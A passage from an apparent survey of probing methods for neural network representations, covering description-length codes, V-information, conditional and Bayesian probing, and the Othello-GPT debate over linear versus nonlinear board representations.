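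Much of the saving didn't require training those layers. A probe on the word vectors alone needed 483 kilobits. The random layers reduced this by 210 kilobits and the trained layers by 274, so mixing each word with its neighbours at random gave about three quarters of the saving. Measured with the online code, the share was a little over 60%. The random layers hadn't computed any tags, so the probe must have learned to tag from the mixture.

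Voita and Titov write that codes are longer for the random network, as one would expect, but their results contain one exception. On the second layer, for the task of matching phrases that refer to the same thing, the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one, although the trained network gave higher accuracy. The online code was 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the random one. The two codes usually agree, but a small difference in one of them is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

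### Later uses

Researchers still use the online code on newer models. Two studies from 2025 report the online codelength as a ratio but define the ratio in opposite ways. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, which tests whether embeddings contain the sound features of letters and phonemes, divides the codelength without a probe by the online codelength, so a higher number means the labels are easier to learn. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* divides the online codelength by the codelength without a probe, so a lower number means the labels are easier to learn.

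*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applied the online code to explanations instead of activations. The explanations give each token in a prompt a score for how much it contributed to the answer. In one test, five language models answered questions that came with a passage contradicting what they had learned in training, so an answer could come from the passage or from memory. A probe then tried to predict which source the model had used, given only the five highest scores in the passage.

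Sun and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the model's choice. They added codelength because mutual information doesn't penalize complexity and its estimates tend to overfit. The two measures showed similar trends. By the mutual-information estimate, scores based on gradients or on attention in the last layer left about 91% of the uncertainty about the model's choice unresolved. The probe had such a small input that it could do little computing of its own, so its failure is easier to interpret than a failure on thousands of activations.

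### How much data to send

Codelength depends on the number of labels Alice has to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Online codelength is the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset, so a representation that gives a shorter codelength than another on a small dataset can give a longer one on a large dataset.

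They found such a reversal in ELMo. With 461 labelled words, the word vectors had the shortest code, at 885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest code, at 52,649, compared with 65,469 for layer 2 and 92,403 for the word vectors.

Whitney and colleagues also give a theoretical example. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the label says whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. One representation is the label with a 5% error rate, and the other is the raw string. A probe that relies on the noisy label uses 0.286 bits per example, however much data there is. A probe on the raw string can find the secret set by solving linear equations. It uses at most 100 bits in total, one for each example whose label can't be worked out from earlier examples, and makes no mistakes after that.

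With 100 examples, the noisy label takes 29 bits and the raw string takes about 100. With 1,000 examples, the noisy label takes 286 bits and the raw string still takes about 100. The noisy label resembles the activations of a network that has computed the answer but sometimes gets it wrong. Given enough data, the raw string has the shorter code, even though the probe has to do all the computation.

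To remove the dependence on dataset size, Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length. The user chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and the measure adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss after training on i examples and the sum has no upper limit. If the available data never brings the loss down to ε, the method reports only a lower bound. This is what it did for every ELMo layer with 461 words and ε = 0.1. With the full dataset, it gave 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, and a lower bound of 40,883 for the word vectors.

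The ranking now depends on ε. In the example with the secret set, a tolerance of 0.3 bits gives the noisy label a surplus of zero and the raw string a surplus of about 70 bits. At 0.2 bits, the noisy label's surplus grows without limit, while the raw string's is about 80 bits. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to choose ε, and recommend setting it to the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. This choice is at least explicit, whereas a dataset's size usually depends on how many labels someone happened to collect.

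In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) adapted the measure to finite data by subtracting n times the final model's loss on new examples from the online codelength. In the example with 1,000 binary labels, this gives the 22 and 608 bits calculated above. They use the measure to ask whether fine-tuning, which continues to train the network itself, brings out an ability the network already has or teaches it a new one.

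Donoway and colleagues predict that the excess per example falls steadily with more data when the network already has the ability, and rises at first when the network has to learn it. They say experiments in a companion paper, on several models of up to 14 billion parameters, confirm both patterns. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand also changed the target task's pattern from the one for learning a new ability to the one for bringing out an existing ability. They caution that the measure tracks how much predictions improve during training and doesn't reveal what a model's representations are like.

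### Accuracy at every level of complexity

The number of bits needed to describe a probe also depends on the prior. The weight in the earlier example, which had to lie within an interval of length 1, took 4 bits to describe under a prior that ran from −8 to 8. Under a prior from −1 to 1, it would take 1 bit if the interval lay inside that range, and no code based on that prior could describe it if the interval lay outside. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours certain probes. The online code has no explicit prior, but the choice of architecture, starting weights and training procedure has a similar effect.

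They instead propose training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a frontier. Researchers can then compare two representations at every level of complexity. In the earlier example of two bits and their product, the frontier for the representation that includes the product reaches 100% accuracy with a linear probe. For the two bits alone, it stays at 75% until the probe has enough hidden units to compute the product. The hypervolume is the area under the frontier up to a fixed complexity, but Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting it without the frontier itself.

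They measured the complexity of linear probes by the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when the matrix uses only a few directions in the activations. For MLP probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled the labels of individual occurrences and tested on the training words, so the measure reflects only the probe's capacity to memorise.

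The results show why simplicity alone is a poor criterion. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes tagged words more accurately from fastText's fixed word vectors than from BERT's activations at every value of the nuclear norm. Even a representation that only identified each word gave better results than BERT. Anyone who trusted the simplest probes would conclude that a word's identity encodes more grammar than BERT does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up each word in the training data gives the right tag for 86% of English words.

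They recommend harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence. On that task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identity alone. In Marathi, however, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText, 0.25 against 0.27. The curves show how complex a probe must be to reach each level of accuracy, but the researcher still has to decide how complex a probe can be before it counts as computing the information rather than reading it.

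### The cost of running a decoder

A short rule takes few bits to describe even when the probe does all the computation. The earlier probe for agreement errors had 405 parameters. At 10 bits per parameter, describing it takes about 4,000 bits, and sending the labels then takes almost no more. In its control task, any code needs about 20,000 bits to send the random labels of the 20,000 verb forms. The real task therefore takes about a fifth as many bits as the control, although the network never made the comparison.

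The code length also depends on what the decoder can do before training. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that only has to find out which of several rules applies. A decoder that already contains 1,024 rules needs 10 bits to select one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If one of those rules tags words from their context, the decoder can tag a whole corpus itself using 10 bits plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A short code is therefore weaker evidence of reading when the decoder is a trained language model than when it is a new probe with random weights.

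Codelength also omits the steps a probe takes to produce each answer, since it counts only the bits that describe the probe or the bits used while learning it. This hardly matters for an MLP probe, which performs the same small number of operations on every input. It matters more for a decoder that can repeat a step or search through possibilities, because such a decoder can take many steps even if its codelength is short.

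Xu and colleagues illustrate usable information with intercepted encrypted messages. If the cipher has a 128-bit key, one decoder could try every key until the message turns into readable text, while another could already contain the key. The second decoder's description is about 128 bits longer, so the first is better by description length. But the first may have to try 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, to read a message that the second reads at once. Whitney and colleagues criticise mutual information for ignoring both the data needed to learn a decoder and the computation needed to run it. Codelength accounts for the data but still ignores the computation.

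The same problem could affect a test of what a network has worked out. Suppose the label indicates whether White can force a win from a given chess position. One network's activations contain the answer, while another's contain only where the pieces are. A short program that plays out every possible continuation could in principle get the right answer from either network's activations, although it would take longer to run than anyone could wait. The second network would then seem to contain the answer, in a form that takes only a few thousand bits to decode. To exclude such a decoder, a measure has to limit the computation behind each answer as well as the length of the description. For the same reason, proposals for training honest reporters include penalties on running time as well as on complexity.

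## Usable information for a limited observer

In their paper on information-theoretic probing, Pimentel and colleagues argue against limiting what a probe may compute. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between activations and labels, so deliberately picking a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate of the same number. Anyone who wants to impose a limit first has to answer this argument.

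Pimentel and colleagues argue that Hewitt and Liang's worry that a successful probe may have just learned the task rests on a false dichotomy. However much it is trained, a probe can tag new sentences better than by guessing only if the network's activations contain information about the tags. In information-theoretic terms, learning the task from the activations is therefore the same as finding the tags encoded in them.

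Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks, which give every word one fixed random tag. This removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best model for a control task is a look-up table with no trained weights, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen. Choosing probes for selectivity thus favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had criticised their MLP probe for mislabelling singular names ending in "s". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall than the linear probe, so it misrepresents the network less often.

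### Control functions

A probe's score still needs a baseline. Where a control task replaces the labels, the control function that Pimentel and colleagues propose replaces the activations. It takes a word's vector R and returns something simpler, c(R). In their experiments, c first works out which word the vector belongs to and then looks up a fixed vector for that word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The fixed vector comes either from fastText or from a table whose entries start out random and change as the probe trains. They call the difference in mutual information the gain:

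G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Because c(R) is a function of R, the true gain equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information R adds about the tag for someone who already knows c(R). The gain therefore can't be negative.

The measured gains were small. For English tags, BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy. In the six languages where the probes did better with fastText, their errors made the estimate negative. For naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits, or about 12% of the entropy, in English.

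*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), a response to this proposal, concludes that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent ways of choosing a probe, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to. But the equivalence holds only for random controls, so it does not cover fastText's trained vectors.

With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would be the information that the rest of a sentence gives about a word's tag. That information depends on English and is the same for every network that preserves its input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations. Their case for the strongest probe is therefore sound if the aim is to measure mutual information, but that measurement doesn't show what the network contributes. They suggest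 that researchers study how easily a decoder can extract the tags. They admit that they have no definition of ease of extraction, but name work by Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt at one.

### Predictive families and V-information

Xu and colleagues measure information for an observer who can use only certain decoders. They call the set of permitted decoders a predictive family, V. Each decoder f in V takes an input x and outputs f[x], which gives a probability to every possible label. It also has an output f[∅] for the case where the observer sees nothing. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can reach or approach:

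H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where "inf" stands for this lowest value over all f in V. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing, with f[∅] in place of f[x]. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

These formulas can be applied to any set of decoders, but only some sets give sensible results. Suppose V contained a single decoder for predicting a fair coin's next flip. With no input, it gives each side a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit. Given the previous flip, it assigns 90% probability to a repeat, and its average loss rises to 1.74 bits. The V-information would be −0.74 bits, although an observer free to ignore the previous flip should lose nothing by seeing it.

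Xu and colleagues require V, the set of decoders available to the observer, to meet a condition they call optional ignorance. If any decoder in V ever outputs some set of probabilities, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities for every input and when given no input, so the observer can always ignore the input. An ordinary probe meets the condition because its weights can be zero, which leaves only its bias terms. Under optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the input is independent of the label.

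If V contains every possible decoder, V-entropy becomes ordinary entropy and V-information becomes mutual information, so the measure that Pimentel and colleagues defend is the special case of an observer without limits. When the label is a number and V contains linear regressions with a fixed error spread, V-information is the label's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. For probes that predict categories and have adjustable constants, H_V(Y) equals H(Y). Adding decoders to V can then only raise V-information, which can't exceed mutual information.

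The main example in Xu and colleagues uses RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but decrypting it requires a private one. Someone who knows the public key and has unlimited computing power can get from the message to its encrypted form and back. Both therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. Now let V be a class of language-processing models. They can predict the topic from the plain text and do almost no better than guessing from the encrypted text. If t is the decryption algorithm and X the encrypted text,

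I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0.

Decryption can create usable information. Under the data-processing inequality, processing data can't increase its mutual information with another variable, but it can increase its V-information. This is why a network's later layers can hold more V-information about the object in a photograph than the pixels do.

### The two bits, calculated

The example of two coin flips, a and b, shows how much depends on V. The label is 1 if they differ. Representation A holds a and b, and representation B also holds their product. Both have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. The V-information, in bits, is:

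| Decoders in V | From A (a, b) | From B (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0 | up to 1 |
| MLP probes | up to 1 | up to 1 |

A linear probe on A computes a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its scores for (a, b) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are c, c + w₂, c + w₁ and c + w₁ + w₂. To predict well, it would have to give low scores to (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the label is 0, and high scores to the other two inputs. But both pairs have the same average score, m = c + (w₁ + w₂)/2. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, each pair's average loss is at least the loss at m. So giving all four inputs the score m never increases the average loss. Since half the labels are 1, the best m is 0.

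That probe has weights of zero. It gives each label a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input. No linear probe does better than ignoring the input, which optional ignorance always allows, so the V-information is 0.

A linear probe can get three of the four inputs right and still have a higher average loss than guessing. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, it gives the correct label a probability of 73% in three cases and 5% in the fourth. The loss is 0.45 bits in each of the first three and 4.40 bits in the fourth, an average of 1.44 bits. In accuracy, the fourth case is just one error among four, while V-information also depends on how confident the probe was in the wrong label.

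On B, a linear probe with weights 10, 10 and −20 and a constant of −5 has a score of 5 when the label is 1 and −5 when it is 0. It assigns the correct label a probability of 99.3%, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Scaling up the weights and constant brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, which is why the usable information is "up to" 1 bit. An MLP probe on A can compute the product in its hidden layer and then do the same.

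Whether A contains the label therefore depends on the observer. For a linear observer, A contains no usable information about the label, and multiplying a by b creates one bit. An MLP observer can already extract that bit from A. V-information can't by itself separate reading from computing, because an MLP probe finds 1 bit in A even if the network that produced A never compared a with b. But V-information does make the researcher's assumption about the observer explicit, because the result always comes with a named set of decoders.

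Unlike mutual information, V-information depends on direction. A linear probe that predicts the pair (a, b) from the label alone can narrow four equally likely pairs down to two, so its loss falls from 2 bits to 1. The linear V-information from the label to A is therefore 1 bit, while from A to the label it is 0. Xu and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with one-way functions. If h is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and V contains everything computable in a reasonable time, then X has far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

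### How well a sample can estimate it

In the coin example, the true probabilities are known, but with real activations a researcher has only a sample. The researcher must estimate V-information by finding the best decoder for that sample, with and without the input. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of this estimate is below a bound with two terms added together. One term grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its decoders can match random noise on a sample of that size, and the other grows with how extreme the decoders' log-probabilities can be. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves the bound.

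A flexible family therefore needs more data for the same guarantee. For the family of all possible decoders, the first term need not shrink at all as the data grows, which fits with how hard it is to estimate mutual information for long vectors. The ability to match random noise is close to what Hewitt and Liang measure with random tags, but here it determines how far to trust an estimate, not whether the probe has read or computed the answer.

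The guarantee can be loose. Xu and colleagues work it out for linear regression. With input and label vectors of length at most 1 and similarly bounded weights, 10,000 examples give an error limit of about 0.31 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) that holds with 90% probability, while the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats. A million examples lower the limit to about 0.03 nats. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the proof assumes that training finds the best decoder for the sample, and for an MLP probe it may not.

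### What a layer adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use V-information in *Conditional probing* to argue that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. They compare BERT to a program that decrypts a document, which is useful work even though it adds no mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues had instead concluded from the data-processing inequality that probing might not be well grounded.

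Hewitt and colleagues then ask how to measure what a particular layer contributes. Researchers often train one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context, and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. The difference can be misleading. For example, a layer might encode the part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't settle it. Such words are rare, so the layer would score below the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the gain over a control function has the same weakness in practice, because it also comes from two separately trained probes.

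Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline. One probe sees the baseline vector B joined to the layer's vector, and the other sees B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance, measured by cross-entropy, estimates the conditional V-information

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

The two coins show how much conditional probing can differ from subtraction. Suppose the baseline contains a and b, and the layer contains only their product. A linear probe on the product gets 0.31 bits, since a product of 1 determines the label and a product of 0 leaves a two-thirds chance that the label is 1. A linear probe on the baseline gets 0 bits, so subtraction gives 0.31 bits for the layer. A linear probe on all three numbers gets the full bit, so conditional probing gives 1 bit for the layer. Shannon's conditional mutual information would be 0, because a and b determine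 their product.

With more than one input, optional ignorance needs a stricter form, in which the observer can ignore any of the inputs and still use the others. Hewitt and colleagues note that an MLP probe with a frozen, random first layer doesn't meet this requirement, because that layer mixes the baseline with the activations. An ordinary MLP meets it, since training can set the weights on either input to zero.

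Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors. These are their results for coarse part-of-speech tags, in bits, with the word vectors as the baseline:

| Method | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 | RoBERTa layer 4 | RoBERTa layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Conditional probing | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

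Conditional probing shows that the information RoBERTa adds from context about parts of speech stays usable almost to the last layer. Subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but most of what fades is information the word vectors already supply. In their work on control tasks, Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's layer 1 beat layer 2 only because a probe could identify the word more easily there. Conditioning halves layer 1's lead, from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so word identity explains only part of it. Conditioning narrows the gap between ELMo's layers only from 0.18 bits to 0.13 for the grammatical relation between a word and its head, and it changes almost nothing for the sentiment of a sentence.

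Conditional probing still measures what a decoder in V can do with the layer. A linear probe can compute little on its own, so these results are fairly easy to credit to the networks. With MLP probes, the same method would give a lower score to a layer that held the product of a and b, because the probe on the baseline could compute the product too.

### An observer who is still learning

V-information assumes that the observer already has the best decoder in V, however many examples it would take to find. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the observer's data instead. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over the weights of its decoder and updates it on N labelled examples, d_N. The Bayesian mutual information is the agent's loss on new examples without the activations minus its loss with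 them:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Unlike V-information, this quantity can be negative. In an example from Pimentel and Cotterell, the agent wrongly expects two independent variables to match more often than chance. If the variables are fair coins, the agent assigns a probability of two thirds to a match before it has seen any data. Seeing the first coin raises its loss on the second from 1 bit to 1.085, so the first coin provides −0.085 bits. The agent has no equivalent of optional ignorance, because it can learn to disregard the first coin only from data.

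Under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the V-information for the agent's family of decoders as the data grow without limit. If the family contains the true distribution, this limit equals Shannon's mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore treat Bayesian mutual information as a curve over the amount of data, and define ease of extraction as how fast the curve rises. They contrast this measure with codelength, which keeps growing with every added example instead of settling at a finite value.

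They plotted such curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Each curve had 50 points, from a single example to the language's whole treebank, and the probes ranged from linear ones to MLPs with two hidden layers. For comparison, they also gave each word a fixed random vector. These vectors contain the same information about a tag as fastText's, because both identify the word. In English, the curve for random vectors rose much more slowly than fastText's but came close to it in the end, as the theory predicts.

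When there were few examples for naming grammatical relations in English, BERT and similar models gave negative information. Probes that used their long vectors overfit the small sample and did worse than predictions based only on how often each label occurred. FastText's vectors gave positive information with the same amount of data. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, another relative of BERT, gave the most information. Pimentel had argued in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech tagging was too easy to be a useful test. He and Cotterell now write that even tagging is hard when examples are scarce.

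Limiting the data has the same weakness as control tasks and codelength when the missing step is a simple rule. An agent with a small MLP could learn from a modest number of examples to compare a subject's number with its verb's, and its curve would rise quickly whether or not the network had made the comparison. The experiments only approximate the theory, because the probes used the single most probable set of weights, whereas a Bayesian agent would average over all possible sets.

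### Comparing a network with its own output

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare whole representations through stitching, a test of whether two networks hold equivalent information. The researcher runs the first layers of one network, passes the activations through a small trained connector and feeds the result into the last layers of the other. If the second network's own activations give a lower loss than the best connector, the difference in loss is their conditional V-information, the usable information they hold beyond the first network's activations. The family V consists of the second network's last layers, with and without a connector in front.

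The connector is therefore part of the observer, and whether A and B are interchangeable depends on which connector is used. If the second network's last layer applies the linear rule to B, a linear connector can't supply the missing product from A, and the stitched network does no better than guessing. An MLP connector can compute the product, so the stitched network loses no accuracy.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) uses conditional V-information to test a claim about hidden knowledge. Several studies found that physical properties are easier to decode from the activations of video diffusion models than from their inputs or outputs, and one described the models as knowing more than they show. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, it computes an estimate of the finished result from its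 activations and the noisy input. The estimate therefore can't contain information that those two lack, and a probe that does better on the activations may only be finding the same information in a form that is easier to decode.

Ghorbani tested this on MDM and MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence into a moving human figure. They output the positions of the joints, so Ghorbani could calculate physical quantities exactly, both for the final motion and for every estimate along the way. One was dynamic balance, which depends on whether the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, is over the feet. The table shows how well several methods predicted the final motion's balance in one version of MDM, a fifth of the way through the process. A score of 1 is perfect:

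| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.84 |
| Balance calculated from the model's estimate | 0.78 |
| Linear probe on the estimate | 0.72 |
| Tuned decoder on a layer | 0.86 |
| Tuned decoder on the estimate | 0.89 |
| Tuned decoder on the estimate and the layer | 0.89 |

The first three rows show the usual comparison, in which the layers appear more informative than the estimate. For the other three, Ghorbani pooled more data and tuned every decoder in the same way, choosing between linear and MLP versions on prompts held out from training. The layer then added nothing to the estimate. The decoder that saw both inputs could use the estimate alone, as optional ignorance requires. Otherwise, the longer input might have lowered the score because it was harder to fit.

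A finding of no gain means little if the method couldn't have detected one, so Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the layer's activations, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 if a decoder used it linearly. The method found a gain of 0.013, which is larger because the tuned decoders extracted more from the signal than a linear decoder would.

Only the speed at which a jumping body falls gave a different result. Adding a layer of MDM to the estimate raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428. Ghorbani proves that, for predictions of this kind, the conditional V-information is half the logarithm of the ratio of unexplained variances, which here is ½ ln(0.649/0.572), or 0.063 nats. The gain in R² fell below 0.02 by three fifths of the way through the process, as the estimate alone became a better predictor. On MotionDiffuse, the gain in R² was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeated fits.

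These conclusions also depend on the decoders and the amount of data. When Ghorbani used only linear decoders, the layers added a little information about balance and flight, up to 0.02 on MDM and 0.05 to 0.07 on MotionDiffuse. With 25 training prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate worked better than every trained decoder. The data-processing inequality allows the activations to contain more information than the estimate, so a more powerful decoder than those Ghorbani tried could still find some in the layers.

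The opposite mistake is to decide too soon that the input lacks some information. Esmati and colleagues, one of the groups that Ghorbani responds to, probed the video generator Wan 2.1 for whether the events in a video were physically possible. A linear probe succeeded on the model's activations but did no better than chance on the compressed video that the model receives as input. The group concluded that the model constructs the information itself.

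Ghorbani reproduced the failure on 360 videos from IntPhys, a test set of possible and impossible events such as objects that vanish. Adding the change from each frame to the next didn't help, since a linear probe can already subtract one frame from another. Ghorbani then gave the probe the absolute size of each change, measured separately in 16 regions of the picture. With this input, the probe ranked the possible video above its impossible counterpart in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Taking an absolute value is a fixed operation that needs no training, but a linear probe can't perform it. A small neural network could in principle learn the operation, but one trained on about 290 of the same compressed videos scored only 54%.

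## Choosing which decoders count as reading

V-information is defined relative to a family of decoders, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one family to another. If a network's activations are just the results of two coin flips, a linear probe gets no information about whether the flips differ, while an MLP probe gets all of it. If researchers choose between these probes only by taste, then whether they say the activations contain the answer also depends on taste.

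Researchers have argued for linear decoders, decoders copied from the network's own parts, and families of decoders that don't depend on the coordinates of the activations. An older idea from the philosophy of computing is to ask how much work a decoder saves by using the activations. A network that learned Othello is a useful test of these proposals because two families of probes gave opposite answers about it, and researchers later found out why.

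### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs many squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, computes 512 numbers for each move at each layer, and has one token for each of the 60 squares that start out empty. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before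 training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than their lowest error of 26.7% on a network with random weights. An MLP probe's error was as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but no lower than 25.4% on the random one. They concluded that the network represents the board in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

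The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted this. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he warned that a strong enough probe could extract the moves and compute the board from them. He noticed a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. The model can therefore predict moves by tracking only whether each disc belongs to the player about to move.

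Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer, in percent, in the 2022 and 2023 papers:

| Probe | Labels | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
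| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tried | 0.4 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP probe on the old ones.

### What the nonlinear probe had to add

Let s be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent and 0 if the square is empty. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is p × s. A probe for colour therefore needs the product of two features, as in the earlier example of subject–verb agreement.

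A linear probe can't compute that product. At best, it can identify the empty squares and guess the colour of the rest. Since 47% of squares are occupied, it would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the error rates of 20.4% and 25.0% in the two papers. The linear probes recovered which squares were occupied and almost nothing else. Even that takes little computation, since a weighted sum over the list of moves shows whether anyone has played on a square.

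Nanda speculates that the MLP probe recovered p and s and combined them. This fits his finding that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, where p doesn't change, was almost perfect and still worked reasonably well on even moves when he reversed its output.

If he is right, the MLP probe both read and computed. The network had worked out s, which depends on the whole history of the game, including every disc that changed colour. The probe then combined s with p, which takes only a few hidden units. Li and colleagues were right that the network had worked out the board, but the nonlinearity came from their labels. The error rate of at least 25.4% on the random network suggests that their probe couldn't replay the game itself. This evidence is limited, because random layers may also scramble the moves into a form that is harder to use than a plain list.

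Whether a property is linearly present depends on how the researcher describes it. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give the example of a network that calculates gravity. If one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects, a researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

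### The argument for linear decoders

One influential reason to treat a weighted sum as special comes from neuroscience, in *Untangling Invariant Object Recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007). An object produces a different pattern of activity on the retina for every position, size and angle. DiCarlo and Cox picture all the patterns for one object as a curved sheet. The sheets for different objects are tangled together in the retina, and later stages of the visual system gradually pull them apart until a flat boundary can separate them. A weighted sum and a threshold are enough to find which side of the boundary a pattern is on, and one neuron can do roughly that with its inputs. So if a linear decoder can identify the object, a neuron at the next stage could in principle do so too.

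In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) argue against the "decoder's dictum", their name for the false inference that a brain region represents whatever a classifier can decode from it. A classifier's success shows that recorded activity differs between two conditions, but the brain may never use the difference. Restricting the classifier to weighted sums doesn't solve this, because it can still combine recordings from thousands of places, and there may be no neuron that receives that combination.

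The point about wiring has less force in a transformer, where every unit in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the whole vector. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of a transformer makes linear structure necessary. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens by multiplying vectors by fixed matrices, and the last layer scores every possible next token by multiplying the final vector by another matrix. These operations are linear. They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in several contexts and such a linear operation can recover it. They prove that the information about any communicable feature lies in the same subspace, or set of directions, in every context.

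The proof is short. If a linear operation recovers the feature, there are weights w for which the weighted sum w · h of the activations h depends only on the feature's value. Two contexts with the same value then have activation vectors that differ only in directions that don't affect the weighted sum. The definition of "communicable" already requires that a weighted sum can recover the feature, so the theorem nearly restates its premise. It doesn't show that a network must store everything it computes in this way. Where linear probes fail to recover the colour of an Othello disc, the colour isn't communicable by this definition, although the activations determine it almost perfectly.

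In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP replacing its linear last layer. The network got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, a pattern known from earlier work on this kind of arithmetic. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a network must develop linear structure if its last layer is linear, but may or may not do so if that layer is nonlinear.

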